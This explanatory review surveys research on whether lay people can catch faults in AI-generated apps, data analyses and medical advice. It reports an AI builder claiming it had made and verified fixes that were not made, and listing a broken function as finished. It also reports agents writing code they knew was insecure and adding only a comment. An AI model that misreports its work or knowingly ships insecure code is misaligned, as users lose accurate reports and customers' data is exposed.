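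These findings are self-reported, and whether people read the code does not show how thoroughly they test the app. Someone who never looks at the code may still try every button, and a professional who always reads it may forget to reload the page. Similar opinions of quality also do not show that non-developers and professionals are equally able to find problems.

After accounting for how long and how much people had used vibe coding, and how much they coded without it, Fawzy and colleagues found that a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who did more coding without AI checked more often. Practice may teach people to check, but careful people may also be more likely to write their own code.

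Scientists also commonly test AI-generated code by running it, as over half of respondents reported doing in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience were more confident in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience were more confident in themselves. Respondents were also more confident in their evaluations when visualizing data than when debugging. This fits the idea that people find visible results easier to judge, though the study measured confidence, not accuracy.

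### How well people find faults by using an app

No published experiment seems to measure how many planted faults non-programmers find by using an app. Few studies compare novices with experts, either. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 144 sources for its question about audiences and tasks but reports no finding on how novices and experts differ.

The closest experiment is by Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*. They gave 100 students three tasks on a platform that hid the code. Students explored a working sample app, then directed an AI system to reproduce it or add features. They could judge progress only by using the resulting app. A grader scored each feature of the finished apps on a four-point scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". The average,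 rescaled to 0–1, was 0.45, which is between "below expectations" and "meets expectations" if the four grades are evenly spaced.

As in the picture-matching experiment, the score reflects prompting skill as well as judgement, and some students may have run out of time. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and a current model would probably leave fewer shortcomings to find. All the students had completed an introductory computer science course, so people without one might do worse. Students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to make better apps (a correlation of 0.39), and a link remained after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. Nobody could see the code, so any advantage from this knowledge must have come from planning, describing or testing the app.

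In a pilot for the same experiment, some students did not know about features of the sample app that mattered for their task, though they were free to try everything. Thorgeirsson and colleagues therefore added a banner that pointed out untried features, and in the main experiment students tried every feature before all but 3 of 300 submissions. Professional testers also miss parts of apps. In *Guided Bug Crush* (2022), ten testers with more than three years' experience explored unfamiliar apps and covered only 57% of their screens or functions on average. A vibe coder may likewise not know about everything the AI added beyond what she asked for.

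Other studies of people checking AI-generated code did not measure how well people who do not read code notice faults. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers planted small bugs in code for 917 programming students, who worked on the code itself. The main user study in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) included non-programmers among its eight participants, but it measured whether the final code passed tests, not how many faults the participants noticed.

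A case study shows that people can find many faults in an app by using it, and how they can miss some. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) tested an app for managing school trips. One of them, who works at a school, had written most of the prompts, and the other, a computer scientist, had added technical specifications. They noticed that a pupil's age stayed the same after they corrected the date of birth. In two financial tables, the column headings had shifted one place to the left, so the figures appeared under the wrong headings. The app's calendar correctly blocked birth dates before 2013, but the form accepted any date typed in, so someone who tried only the calendar would have concluded that the rule worked.

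They reported these and other faults to Google AI Studio, which replied that it had made and verified all the corrections. When they tested again, the form still accepted birth dates in the future and in the year 1. The app also produced backup files that Microsoft Access couldn't open, although the AI had listed this function as finished. After another round of corrections, the AI again reported success, but users still couldn't copy selected parts of a report. They therefore had to repeat the tests to find out whether the AI had fixed a fault.

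Mancas and Mancas conclude that even non-developers can get a bug-free app in this way. One case can't establish that, especially when one of the two testers is a computer scientist. They also had no independent list of faults, so we can't tell how many they missed.

### Faults that normal use does not reveal

An app can do everything its owner wants and still expose customers' data. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source apps that people had built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable. They randomly picked 200 of the 984 that were web apps running on the public internet. AI agents searched the code for security faults, and two of the researchers then checked each remaining candidate in the code and on the live site, confirming 1,186 faults. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one fault, and about two-thirds of the faults were high or critical severity.

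The researchers did not audit comparable apps written by people, so the study doesn't show that vibe-coded apps are less secure. It also doesn't look separately at builders who can't read code. The apps came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and many of their owners may be programmers.

Deng and colleagues traced 658 of the 1,186 faults (55.5%) to security rules that the user's request had not mentioned, such as checking on the server whether a visitor may see a record. Breaking these rules often doesn't visibly change what the app does, so an owner who tests only the features she asked for has no reason to notice the fault.

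Owners who do not read code can still expose some security faults easily. One app asked for an email address and a password but let people in after looking up only the email address. The code contained a note to add the password check later. An owner who signed in with her own password would see nothing wrong, but she could find the fault by typing a wrong one. The owner of a booking app could copy the web address of a private page, sign out, and see whether the page still opens.

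Other faults would probably escape even an imaginative lay tester, because the app could look normal on the screen. One app tried to encrypt the tokens that give access to users' accounts with Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. Another required a key for its new functions but left 11 older ones open to anyone who called them directly. A third exported backups of its database, which the owner published on GitHub along with the code, apparently without realising that they contained users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

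Lay users can't find many of these faults themselves, so Deng and colleagues also tested ways to prevent them. They took 70 of the faults, restored each app to its state before the fault appeared, and asked an AI agent for the same function again. With a short request like one a non-expert might write, the fault returned in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%. Asking the agent to review its changes made little difference (23.8%), and with a detailed technical request the fault returned in 45.7% of runs. The results suggest that a few extra words can help, though the user can't see on the screen whether they worked. The test used only faults that had already occurred once, so these percentages don't estimate how often new apps are insecure.

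Across all versions of the test, the fault returned in 434 runs. In 90 of these, the agent explicitly recognized the risk but still wrote the insecure code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. If the warning is only in the code, a user who doesn't read code won't see it.

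## Data analyses judged by marketing and sales staff

A marketing manager who asks an AI system what price to charge for a television gets a few paragraphs and a number, which she can't test the way an app's owner can test a button by clicking it. If she uses that price, the sales figures that follow may not show whether it was right. Her judgment of the answer therefore depends largely on what she notices while reading it.

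Virk and Liu tested this in two surveys of people in marketing, sales or business development. Participants had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Eighteen of the 26 who described their habits used tools such as ChatGPT daily or weekly to analyse data.

### Eight analyses and a bonus for finding mistakes

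In the first survey, ten participants each read eight analyses of the same data, which covered 27 weeks of marketing and sales at an invented television company. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, wrote and ran the code for the analyses. Participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results.

Participants had good reason to look for mistakes. Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, then list any shortcomings, including steps the AI had left out. The three who did best earned $6 on top of the $8 fee.

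Virk and Liu had found at least one flaw in every analysis. The table gives an example from each and shows which flaws they considered likely to lead directly to a poor decision.

| Question for the AI | Example of a flaw | Risk of a poor decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which new variables help predict sales? | It adds none for the delayed effect of marketing | No |
| Which model predicts sales best? | It reports the model's quality as a number that is hard to interpret | Yes |
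| What would maximise sales? | It "optimises" a competitor's online advertising | Yes |
| How much would the best price between $800 and $1,200 raise sales? | It tests only $1,000 | Yes |
| Why do weeks with similar marketing differ? | It mentions outside factors but does not discuss any, such as holidays | No |
| What drives growth over several weeks? | It compares sales with the same week's marketing, not earlier weeks' | Yes |
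| Why do sales peak on certain dates? | It ignores holidays | No |
| How do promotions and discounts affect sales? | It assumes that each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Yes |

Participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws. Only one person reported many of them, and everyone missed some that could lead to bad decisions. All ten overlooked that the AI had searched for the best level of advertising only within the range the company had already tried. Spending more than before is an obvious option, but the request asked for "reasonable ranges", so some participants may have thought the limit sensible.

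Virk and Liu report that participants identified 79 flaws. Of these, 72.2% involved data science, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% required knowledge of neither. The categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100. For example, the number that was hard to interpret was a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales) of about 133,936,095. A statistician could object to it on technical grounds, and any reader could object that she can't tell from it whether the predictions are good. Its square root, about 11,573, is in the same units as sales, but she would still need to know what sales usually are to judge it.

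The overlap probably affects the total as well. The three percentages match 39, 18 and 22 flaws out of 54, and these counts add up to 79, so there were probably 54 flaws, some of them counted once for each category. The 40.7% covers only the flaws that participants found, so it doesn't show how many of the missed ones were easy.

### A price range tested at one price

A reader could catch the pricing flaw without statistics, just by checking which prices the AI tried. The task was to find the best price in a range, which requires comparing at least two prices. The AI tried only $1,000, so even a perfect sales estimate for that price would not answer the question. Five of the ten participants reported this flaw.

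Suppose that the company now charges $1,100, and that customers would respond to other prices as in this invented example.

| Price | Televisions sold per week | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 660 | $528,000 |
| $900 | 600 | $540,000 |
| $1,000 | 500 | $500,000 |
| $1,100 | 400 | $440,000 |
| $1,200 | 300 | $360,000 |

If nobody notices the flaw, the company cuts its price to $1,000 and its revenue rises by $60,000 a week. At $900, revenue would have risen by $100,000. The manager has cost the company $40,000 a week in revenue, but she sees only that revenue rose, which seems to confirm the analysis.

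### Stated errors and missing steps

Participants objected to something in the AI's account more often than they noticed an omission. In the first task, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added. Most did not notice that it had ignored seasonal patterns when explaining sales peaks, though anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. The pricing flaw is also an omission, but the range in the question is a clue to the missing step.

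In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company, with equal numbers of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Without AI help, participants edited a plan for a data analysis and then criticised a finished analysis. Both concerned which employees had adopted an AI assistant, and whether its use was related to time spent in meetings and on email. The researchers had planted eight flaws, three of them only in the finished analysis.

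| Planted flaw | Found in the plan (of 20) | Found in the finished analysis (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used the assistant | 12 | 5 |
| Measures adoption in only one way | 9 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 |
| Draws conclusions from an arbitrary cut-off | 4 | 2 |
| Uses an unsuitable bar chart | 4 | 4 |
| Scales the chart so that tiny differences look large | – | 3 |
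| Describes data cleaning that the code does not do | – | 0 |
| Never states that the analysis found no relationship | – | 0 |

About half the participants noticed that the analysis left out seniority. They had a list of relevant data columns that included it, so they could see what the analysis had not used. A list like this may help readers notice missing steps in general, because they don't have to think of the steps unprompted.

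No one reported the last flaw, which was that the write-up never stated that there was practically no correlation. It explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean, but the correlations were about −0.005, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Readers had to compare the text with the numbers to notice this. Some participants may have noticed flaws without writing them down, so the counts could be somewhat low.

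### An account divided into steps

Virk and Liu thought readers might have missed the flaws because they overlooked AI decisions buried in paragraphs, or because they accepted the decisions when no alternative came to mind. In the second survey, 18 new participants read new AI answers to the eight questions. Each participant read four answers as separate steps and the other four as steps with two alternatives each. For example, one alternative to the mean squared error was R-squared, the share of the variation in sales that a model accounts for.

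With steps alone, 8 of 9 participants found the pricing flaw. With steps and alternatives, 4 of 9 did, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. The steps may have made the single price easier to spot, while the alternatives may have distracted participants from it. A reader weighing two unfamiliar statistical methods may forget to check whether the AI answered the question.

But these groups are very small. If the format made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 would occur by chance about 13% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, and one at least as large as that between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 about 14% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because Virk and Liu saw a substantial improvement from the steps for only this flaw, and among dozens of flaws, one may well show a large gap by luck. The comparison with the first survey also involves different people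 and newly generated answers.

The results for whole tasks were mixed. Participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, by a large margin, but on three others, including pricing, they found fewer than those who saw only the steps. The flaws they found had little to do with the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may have prompted people to think harder. Neither work experience nor time spent explained why some participants correctly recognized an alternative as better than the AI's choice and others didn't.

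### How far the surveys reach

The surveys support the conclusion that such readers can't be relied on to catch flaws, but they don't establish a detection rate, because five out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. Every analysis was flawed, so the surveys also can't show how often readers would reject a sound one. Some objections were mistaken. For example, one participant thought the AI should have used more data to test its model than to train it.

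Newer models would probably avoid many of Llama 3.1's mistakes, so the surveys reveal little about how often current analyses are wrong.

Participants had an easier task than ordinary users in one respect. The model rewrote its code until it ran without errors, and Virk and Liu corrected the accounts where they did not match the code. An ordinary user may read about a step that the code never carried out, like the data cleaning in Ma and colleagues' test, and could not discover this from the account alone.

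In other respects, their task was harder than that of a manager who knows her own company and can ask the AI for a chart. Several participants wanted charts or concrete forecasts, and a chief marketing officer complained that nothing backed up the results.

### How trained analysts check

Trained analysts check differently when they can see the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals with data analysis experience examine analyses by an OpenAI tool. Eight of the ten analyses contained errors. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original data and the tables from each intermediate step.

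In 41 of 52 checks, participants began by following the AI's procedure. Once something looked wrong, they often turned to the data. When the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products, one analyst saw in the tables that it had missed the brand "Nivea Men". Another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. A finance manager wanted to check whether the percentages in a table added up to 100. None of these checks requires programming, and 13 of the 22 participants had no more than basic programming skills. But two of the three require seeing the tables, not just a summary of the methods.

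Even a careful check can fail if the analyst relies on the AI's account to decide what the answer should be. One task was to count the different products that customers had bought in November and returned, but the AI counted individual units. One analyst went through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what result to expect. The AI's wrong total matched, so the analyst accepted it. Gu and colleagues don't report an overall accuracy, but in at least 5 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses, their records don't show the analyst noticing a problem. Analysts often found errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions, such as how it had interpreted a column of hotel rankings.

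In the main part of their study, Ma and colleagues gave their 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. If the AI labels everyone who works more than ten hours a week outside office hours as "likely to leave", and then trains a model to predict that label from the same working hours, the model will be almost perfectly accurate. This is because the label is calculated from the data the model is given, so the accuracy would be just as high if overworked employees never left.

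Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had an error of this kind and didn't notice it. Four of the 11 were among the participants more experienced in data science. The only two participants who recognized or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists. People who don't know about this error find high accuracy reassuring, even though it can be a sign of the error.

Asking the AI to check its own work did not solve the problem. One participant had agents criticise each other, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both got results that looked complete but still contained the circular error. People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but their work was not measurably better.

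### Tools for double-checking

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "co-audit tools" for software that helps people check AI output, with spreadsheets as its main example. Such tools are particularly useful for private data. A user can check a public fact with a search engine, as some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents did, but she can't use one to check whether an AI has added up her company's sales correctly.

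*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows the steps behind a number when the user points at it. In the paper's example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile users in South Africa leave between adding something to their basket and starting to pay. The steps show that 67.3% of all these users added something to their basket and 36% went on to the checkout, and that 31.3% is the difference. Of those who added something, about 47% left before the checkout (31.3 ÷ 67.3). A manager who took 31.3% to be the share of this smaller group who left would seriously underestimate the problem.

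Law and colleagues tested such displays with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Each rated ten statements about a web shop, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One wrong statement gave a figure for visitors aged 45 to 70, although the AI had failed to select that age group. The table shows the average ratings.

| | No explanation | Code | Steps, with errors marked in red |
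|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, participants rated the wrong statements no lower than the correct ones. The steps appeared to help them distinguish the two much better, but red marks in the steps already identified every error. The experiment shows that people believe a checker that is always right, but not whether they could find an error in unmarked steps. The display also marked correct claims in blue. If a real checker missed an error, it would mark the wrong claim blue, and users would probably trust that claim more than if they had seen no explanation.

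Another approach is to involve the user while the AI works. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built a spreadsheet agent called Pista that pauses after each step, explains it and lets the user change it. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, tried Pista and an ordinary agent. With Pista, they could explain more of what the agent had done. An average of 2.12 issues came to light per session with Pista, compared with 1.75 with the ordinary agent, but these counts included issues that the tool had pointed out. Participants completed about half the subtasks with either agent. One participant said that thorough checking felt less necessary because they trusted Pista more.

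Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested an agent that asks questions and presents a plan before editing the spreadsheet. The 24 participants used it for personal tasks such as making a budget or choosing a film. They answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only 10 participants changed the first plan. People may find it easier to answer questions about what they want than to find fault with a proposal. That could explain why Virk and Liu's alternatives, which were mostly about statistical methods, helped unevenly. Participants preferred the planning agent, but their finished spreadsheets differed little from those they made without it, and the study did not measure whether the spreadsheets were correct.

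### Why the results may not expose a bad analysis

Staff can check some analyses against later results. If an AI model forecasts next month's sales, a manager can compare the forecast with the actual figures once the month is over. Explanations and advice are harder to test.

Suppose an AI credits a promotion for a company's sales peak every December and ignores the holidays. The company repeats the promotion each December and sales peak again, so every new year of data fits the wrong explanation as well as the right one. The company could learn more by skipping the promotion in some regions and comparing sales, but it has little reason to risk a good season when the analysis seems to be working. Published collections of failures, such as the one examined in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), can't show how common such cases are because they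 include only failures that someone has discovered.

The television company could test its price the same way, by charging $900 in some shops for a few weeks. But a manager who missed the flaw in the analysis would have no reason to doubt that $1,000 is the best price, and so no reason to run the test.

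## Medical advice used by the public

Someone who follows wrong medical advice may never find out that it was wrong. Most minor illnesses pass whatever the patient does, so she may credit advice that made no difference. If the illness is serious, she may discover the mistake too late. Researchers therefore often use invented cases, for which doctors can agree on the right answer in advance.

### Ten illnesses on paper

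Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used such cases in a preregistered trial (one whose plan is filed beforehand). They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine.

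Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student develops a crippling headache on a night out with friends. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. The scenario also includes, as distractions, that he drinks regularly, has six flatmates and has just finished his exams.

Participants answered two questions about a scenario. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had agreed on the correct answers. On the first question, participants succeeded if they named at least one relevant condition, even alongside wrong ones. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the tissues that cover it, and needs to go to hospital immediately.

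Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines their results with the scores for each model from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models | 94.9% | 56.3% |
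| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using LLMs did no better than the control group on either question, and they seem to have done worse on the first. VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, which covers an early version of the paper, reports that 47.0% of the control group named a relevant condition. It also says the control group was 76% more likely to do so than the LLM users, but 47.0% is only about 36% more than the LLM users' 34.5%. The 76% figure probably compares odds instead of percentages.

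### Two descriptions of one headache

Two participants given the scenario about the student asked GPT-4o for help. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints both exchanges.

One participant wrote of a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids, an over-the-counter painkiller, and consulting a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other participant also mentioned the stiff neck and the light, but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this participant to seek emergency care because of a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis.

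The first participant had left out the sudden onset, and GPT-4o did not prompt for it. This omission is only part of the explanation, because the first participant had reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, both of which GPT-4o listed among the reasons for concern in its answer to the second participant.

The first participant had little basis for judging the reply, which fitted the message, sounded sensible and ended with a standard precaution. Spotting the error required knowing that a sudden start changes what a headache may be a sign of. Asking again in different words might have exposed the problem by producing the opposite advice, but two matching replies would not have shown that the advice was right.

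### Where the right answer got lost

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems. Users often did not know what to tell the model, small changes in wording led to very different replies, and the replies mixed good and bad information that users struggled to tell apart. Only the third problem is about users' ability to judge an output.

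VentureBeat reports that GPT-4o suggested at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the full scenario | 94.7% | – |
| GPT-4o converses with a participant | 65.7% | 29.0 points |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% | over 31.2 points |

Slightly more than half of the loss therefore occurred after GPT-4o made its suggestions. Even if every participant who answered correctly got the condition from GPT-4o, participants left it out of their answers in at least 47% of the conversations in which it appeared (1 − 34.5 ÷ 65.7).

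The loss before that point comes from both users' omissions and the model's mistakes. For example, one participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow a takeaway, but did not say where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. The correct answer was gallstones, which Command R+ had not suggested, so the participant had no chance to accept or reject it.

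According to The Star, about half of the mistakes appeared to result from user error, such as leaving out important symptoms. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the researchers reviewed 30 conversations by hand. If the estimate comes from those 30, the true share could plausibly be between 31% and 69%. The mistakes attributed to user error also overlap with the losses in the table, because a participant can leave out a symptom, still get the right suggestion, and then drop that suggestion.

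Participants do not seem to have been good at picking the right suggestions. The Decoder reports that the models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation and that users kept about 1.33, or 60%. Someone choosing 60% of the suggestions at random would keep a single relevant one 60% of the time. With GPT-4o, this would produce a correct answer in about 39% of cases (60% of 65.7%), more than participants achieved. The calculation is rough because it applies averages for all three models to GPT-4o. The relevant condition may also have appeared more often in long lists, where it is easier to miss.

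Users sometimes drop a suggestion without carefully considering it. Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on the trial, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, reports that by the end of a chat, users often no longer considered the diagnosis a real possibility. Researchers could separate these causes by asking participants right after the chat which conditions the model had suggested, and then how likely each one was.

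The results for level of care are different. The models alone were wrong in 43.7% of cases on average, and people using them were wrong in over 55.8%, so most of the users' errors would have remained even if they had described everything perfectly and followed the advice. The level of care matters more to patients than the diagnosis, because the student can get to hospital in time without knowing the name of his condition.

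### Why simulated patients did better

Developers often test chatbots with a second LLM in the role of the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues also tried this, instructing an LLM to play a patient who uses the scenario and the chatbot's help to work out what is wrong. They told it to write short messages in everyday language and not to use medical knowledge or invent symptoms. According to VentureBeat, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did.

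Bean and colleagues found that neither simulated patients nor multiple-choice medical questions could predict when a model would fail with real users. Developers therefore can't reliably learn which chatbot works best for people by taking simulated patients' scores and subtracting the roughly 26 points by which they exceed real users' scores.

One likely reason is that telling an LLM to ignore its medical knowledge doesn't remove it. A model that has learned why a sudden headache is dangerous may still mention that the headache came on suddenly, and may recognise the right diagnosis when the chatbot suggests it. The trial did not test this explanation, but other research supports it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people, and in which characters played by LLMs revealed knowledge they were not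 supposed to have.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users also wrote longer, more readable messages than real users, made fewer grammatical errors and gave chatbots much more positive feedback. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, generally came closer to real behaviour. To stand in for real users seeking medical advice, such a model would also have to overlook and forget diagnoses about as often as people do.

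### Lay readers rating medical answers

Participants in the trial judged the replies to their own messages. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed people fixed questions and answers, which isolated judgement better. The details and figures here come from the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

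The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians marked whether each answer was accurate with "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1). Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the rest as low accuracy. The researchers then selected 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 from HealthTap's doctors.

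In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it on other qualities from 1 to 5.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Tendency to follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Ease of understanding the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

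If every low-accuracy answer was wrong, the participants' false positive rate was 87%. On an equal mix of high- and low-accuracy AI answers, they would be right about 95% of the former and 13% of the latter, for an average of 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

However, some of the answers in the "low accuracy" group may have been adequate, so 87% may overstate how readily lay readers accept bad advice. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scores 9 points and falls into this group. The physicians also knew they were grading AI. In a further test, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while those who did not know found no significant difference.

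The doctors' answers are also a weak standard of comparison. Doctors had posted them on a forum, often tersely and with typos, which may explain why readers found them harder to understand. In one case, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader who saw only GPT-3's reply would have little reason to question it, because it sounds cautious and contains no obvious contradiction.

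In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. But as with AI-generated pictures, identifying the source is a different skill from identifying errors.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a literature review, summarises another study in which experts and non-experts evaluated 94 answers by ChatGPT-4.0 to questions with incomplete information. Both groups judged 31% of the answers correct, and agreement between them was 34%. If that figure is the share of answers on which they gave the same verdict, they disagreed on about two-thirds. The summary doesn't show which group was more lenient.

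Lay people can also reject good advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read cases in which a chatbot told patients they did not need medicine. Some participants expected a consultation to end in treatment and dismissed the chatbot as useless or a possible scam. They judged the advice partly by whether it resembled the care they had received, which is a poor guide if their doctors had prescribed unnecessary drugs.

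### Tests of newer models

The models in the trial are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that ChatGPT's newer models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could reduce the losses when users leave something out.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and reveal the danger later. In one, the patient first writes that a leg is sore, "maybe pulled it". In later messages, the patient mentions a plan to massage the leg, and also reports using hormonal contraception and having swelling in one calf after a long journey, which together suggest a blood clot.

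In 8 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply included at least three questions relevant to how urgent the case was. But in 9 of the 12, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. All three models treated the sore leg as a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a clot. A patient who gets this advice at the top of a long reply may close the chat before reaching the questions.

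Hua and colleagues then told the three models to ask questions before giving advice, and none gave self-care advice in its first reply. But in a case where a vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, only one model asked at the start about chronic illness or medication.

The cases were designed to mislead, and each ran only once per model and condition, so these counts don't estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. Early advice is not always dangerous. When patients announced an unsafe action, such as massaging the leg, the models corrected them in 8 of 9 conversations even without the special instruction.

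Hua and colleagues also summarise a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results partly depend on how researchers set up the test.

Neither test of newer models measured what lay users concluded from the replies, so neither shows whether the gap between a model alone and a person using it has narrowed. Better questions could close only part of that gap. Suppose a new model mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations, as GPT-4o did when given the full scenario. If users still kept the condition at most 53% of the time, as with GPT-4o, they would name it in no more than about half of cases. A model might help users more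 by giving one clear recommendation than by adding to a list of possibilities, provided the recommendation is right.

*The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* is a larger trial, sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, that enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its registry entry, participants first guess a diagnosis unaided, then use either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also planned to compare them with the LLM alone and with doctors. This design could show whether the LLM improves on people's first guesses, which Bean and colleagues could only infer by comparing different groups.

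### Invented illness and real illness

Ethan Goh, who leads a network for AI research at Stanford, pointed out in the same New York Times article that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. A real patient knows her symptoms firsthand and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. She also has more reason to read the reply carefully than a participant with an assigned goal.

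Real illness can also make the task harder. Participants had the relevant facts in writing and could have copied them into the chat. A patient has to decide which of her sensations and habits are worth mentioning, perhaps while in pain or embarrassed.

Records of real use show that people leave out information about their own health too. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected about 11,000 real conversations about health, containing about 25,000 user messages. Some users gave incomplete context, and some asked leading questions that could prompt a chatbot to agree with them. The conversations averaged little more than two user messages each, so many gave the chatbot few chances to ask for missing information. The conversations have no confirmed diagnoses, so they can't show how often users ended up with the right answer.

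The control group worked on the same invented illnesses, so their artificiality could explain why people with chatbots did no better only if it handicapped chatbot users more than search users. This is possible, because chatbot users may have to answer questions about details that the scenario leaves out, while search users don't.

Studies with real patients avoid the problem but may measure something different. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people used an AI agent in the Google Health app to prepare for their own upcoming appointments. All three groups used the same interface with different instructions to the agent, so the study compares agent designs and has no group that went without AI. These patients also see a doctor afterwards who can correct a misunderstanding, whereas a person who decides at home that her headache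 is a migraine may not see a doctor.

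## Shopping advice rated before and after the result is known

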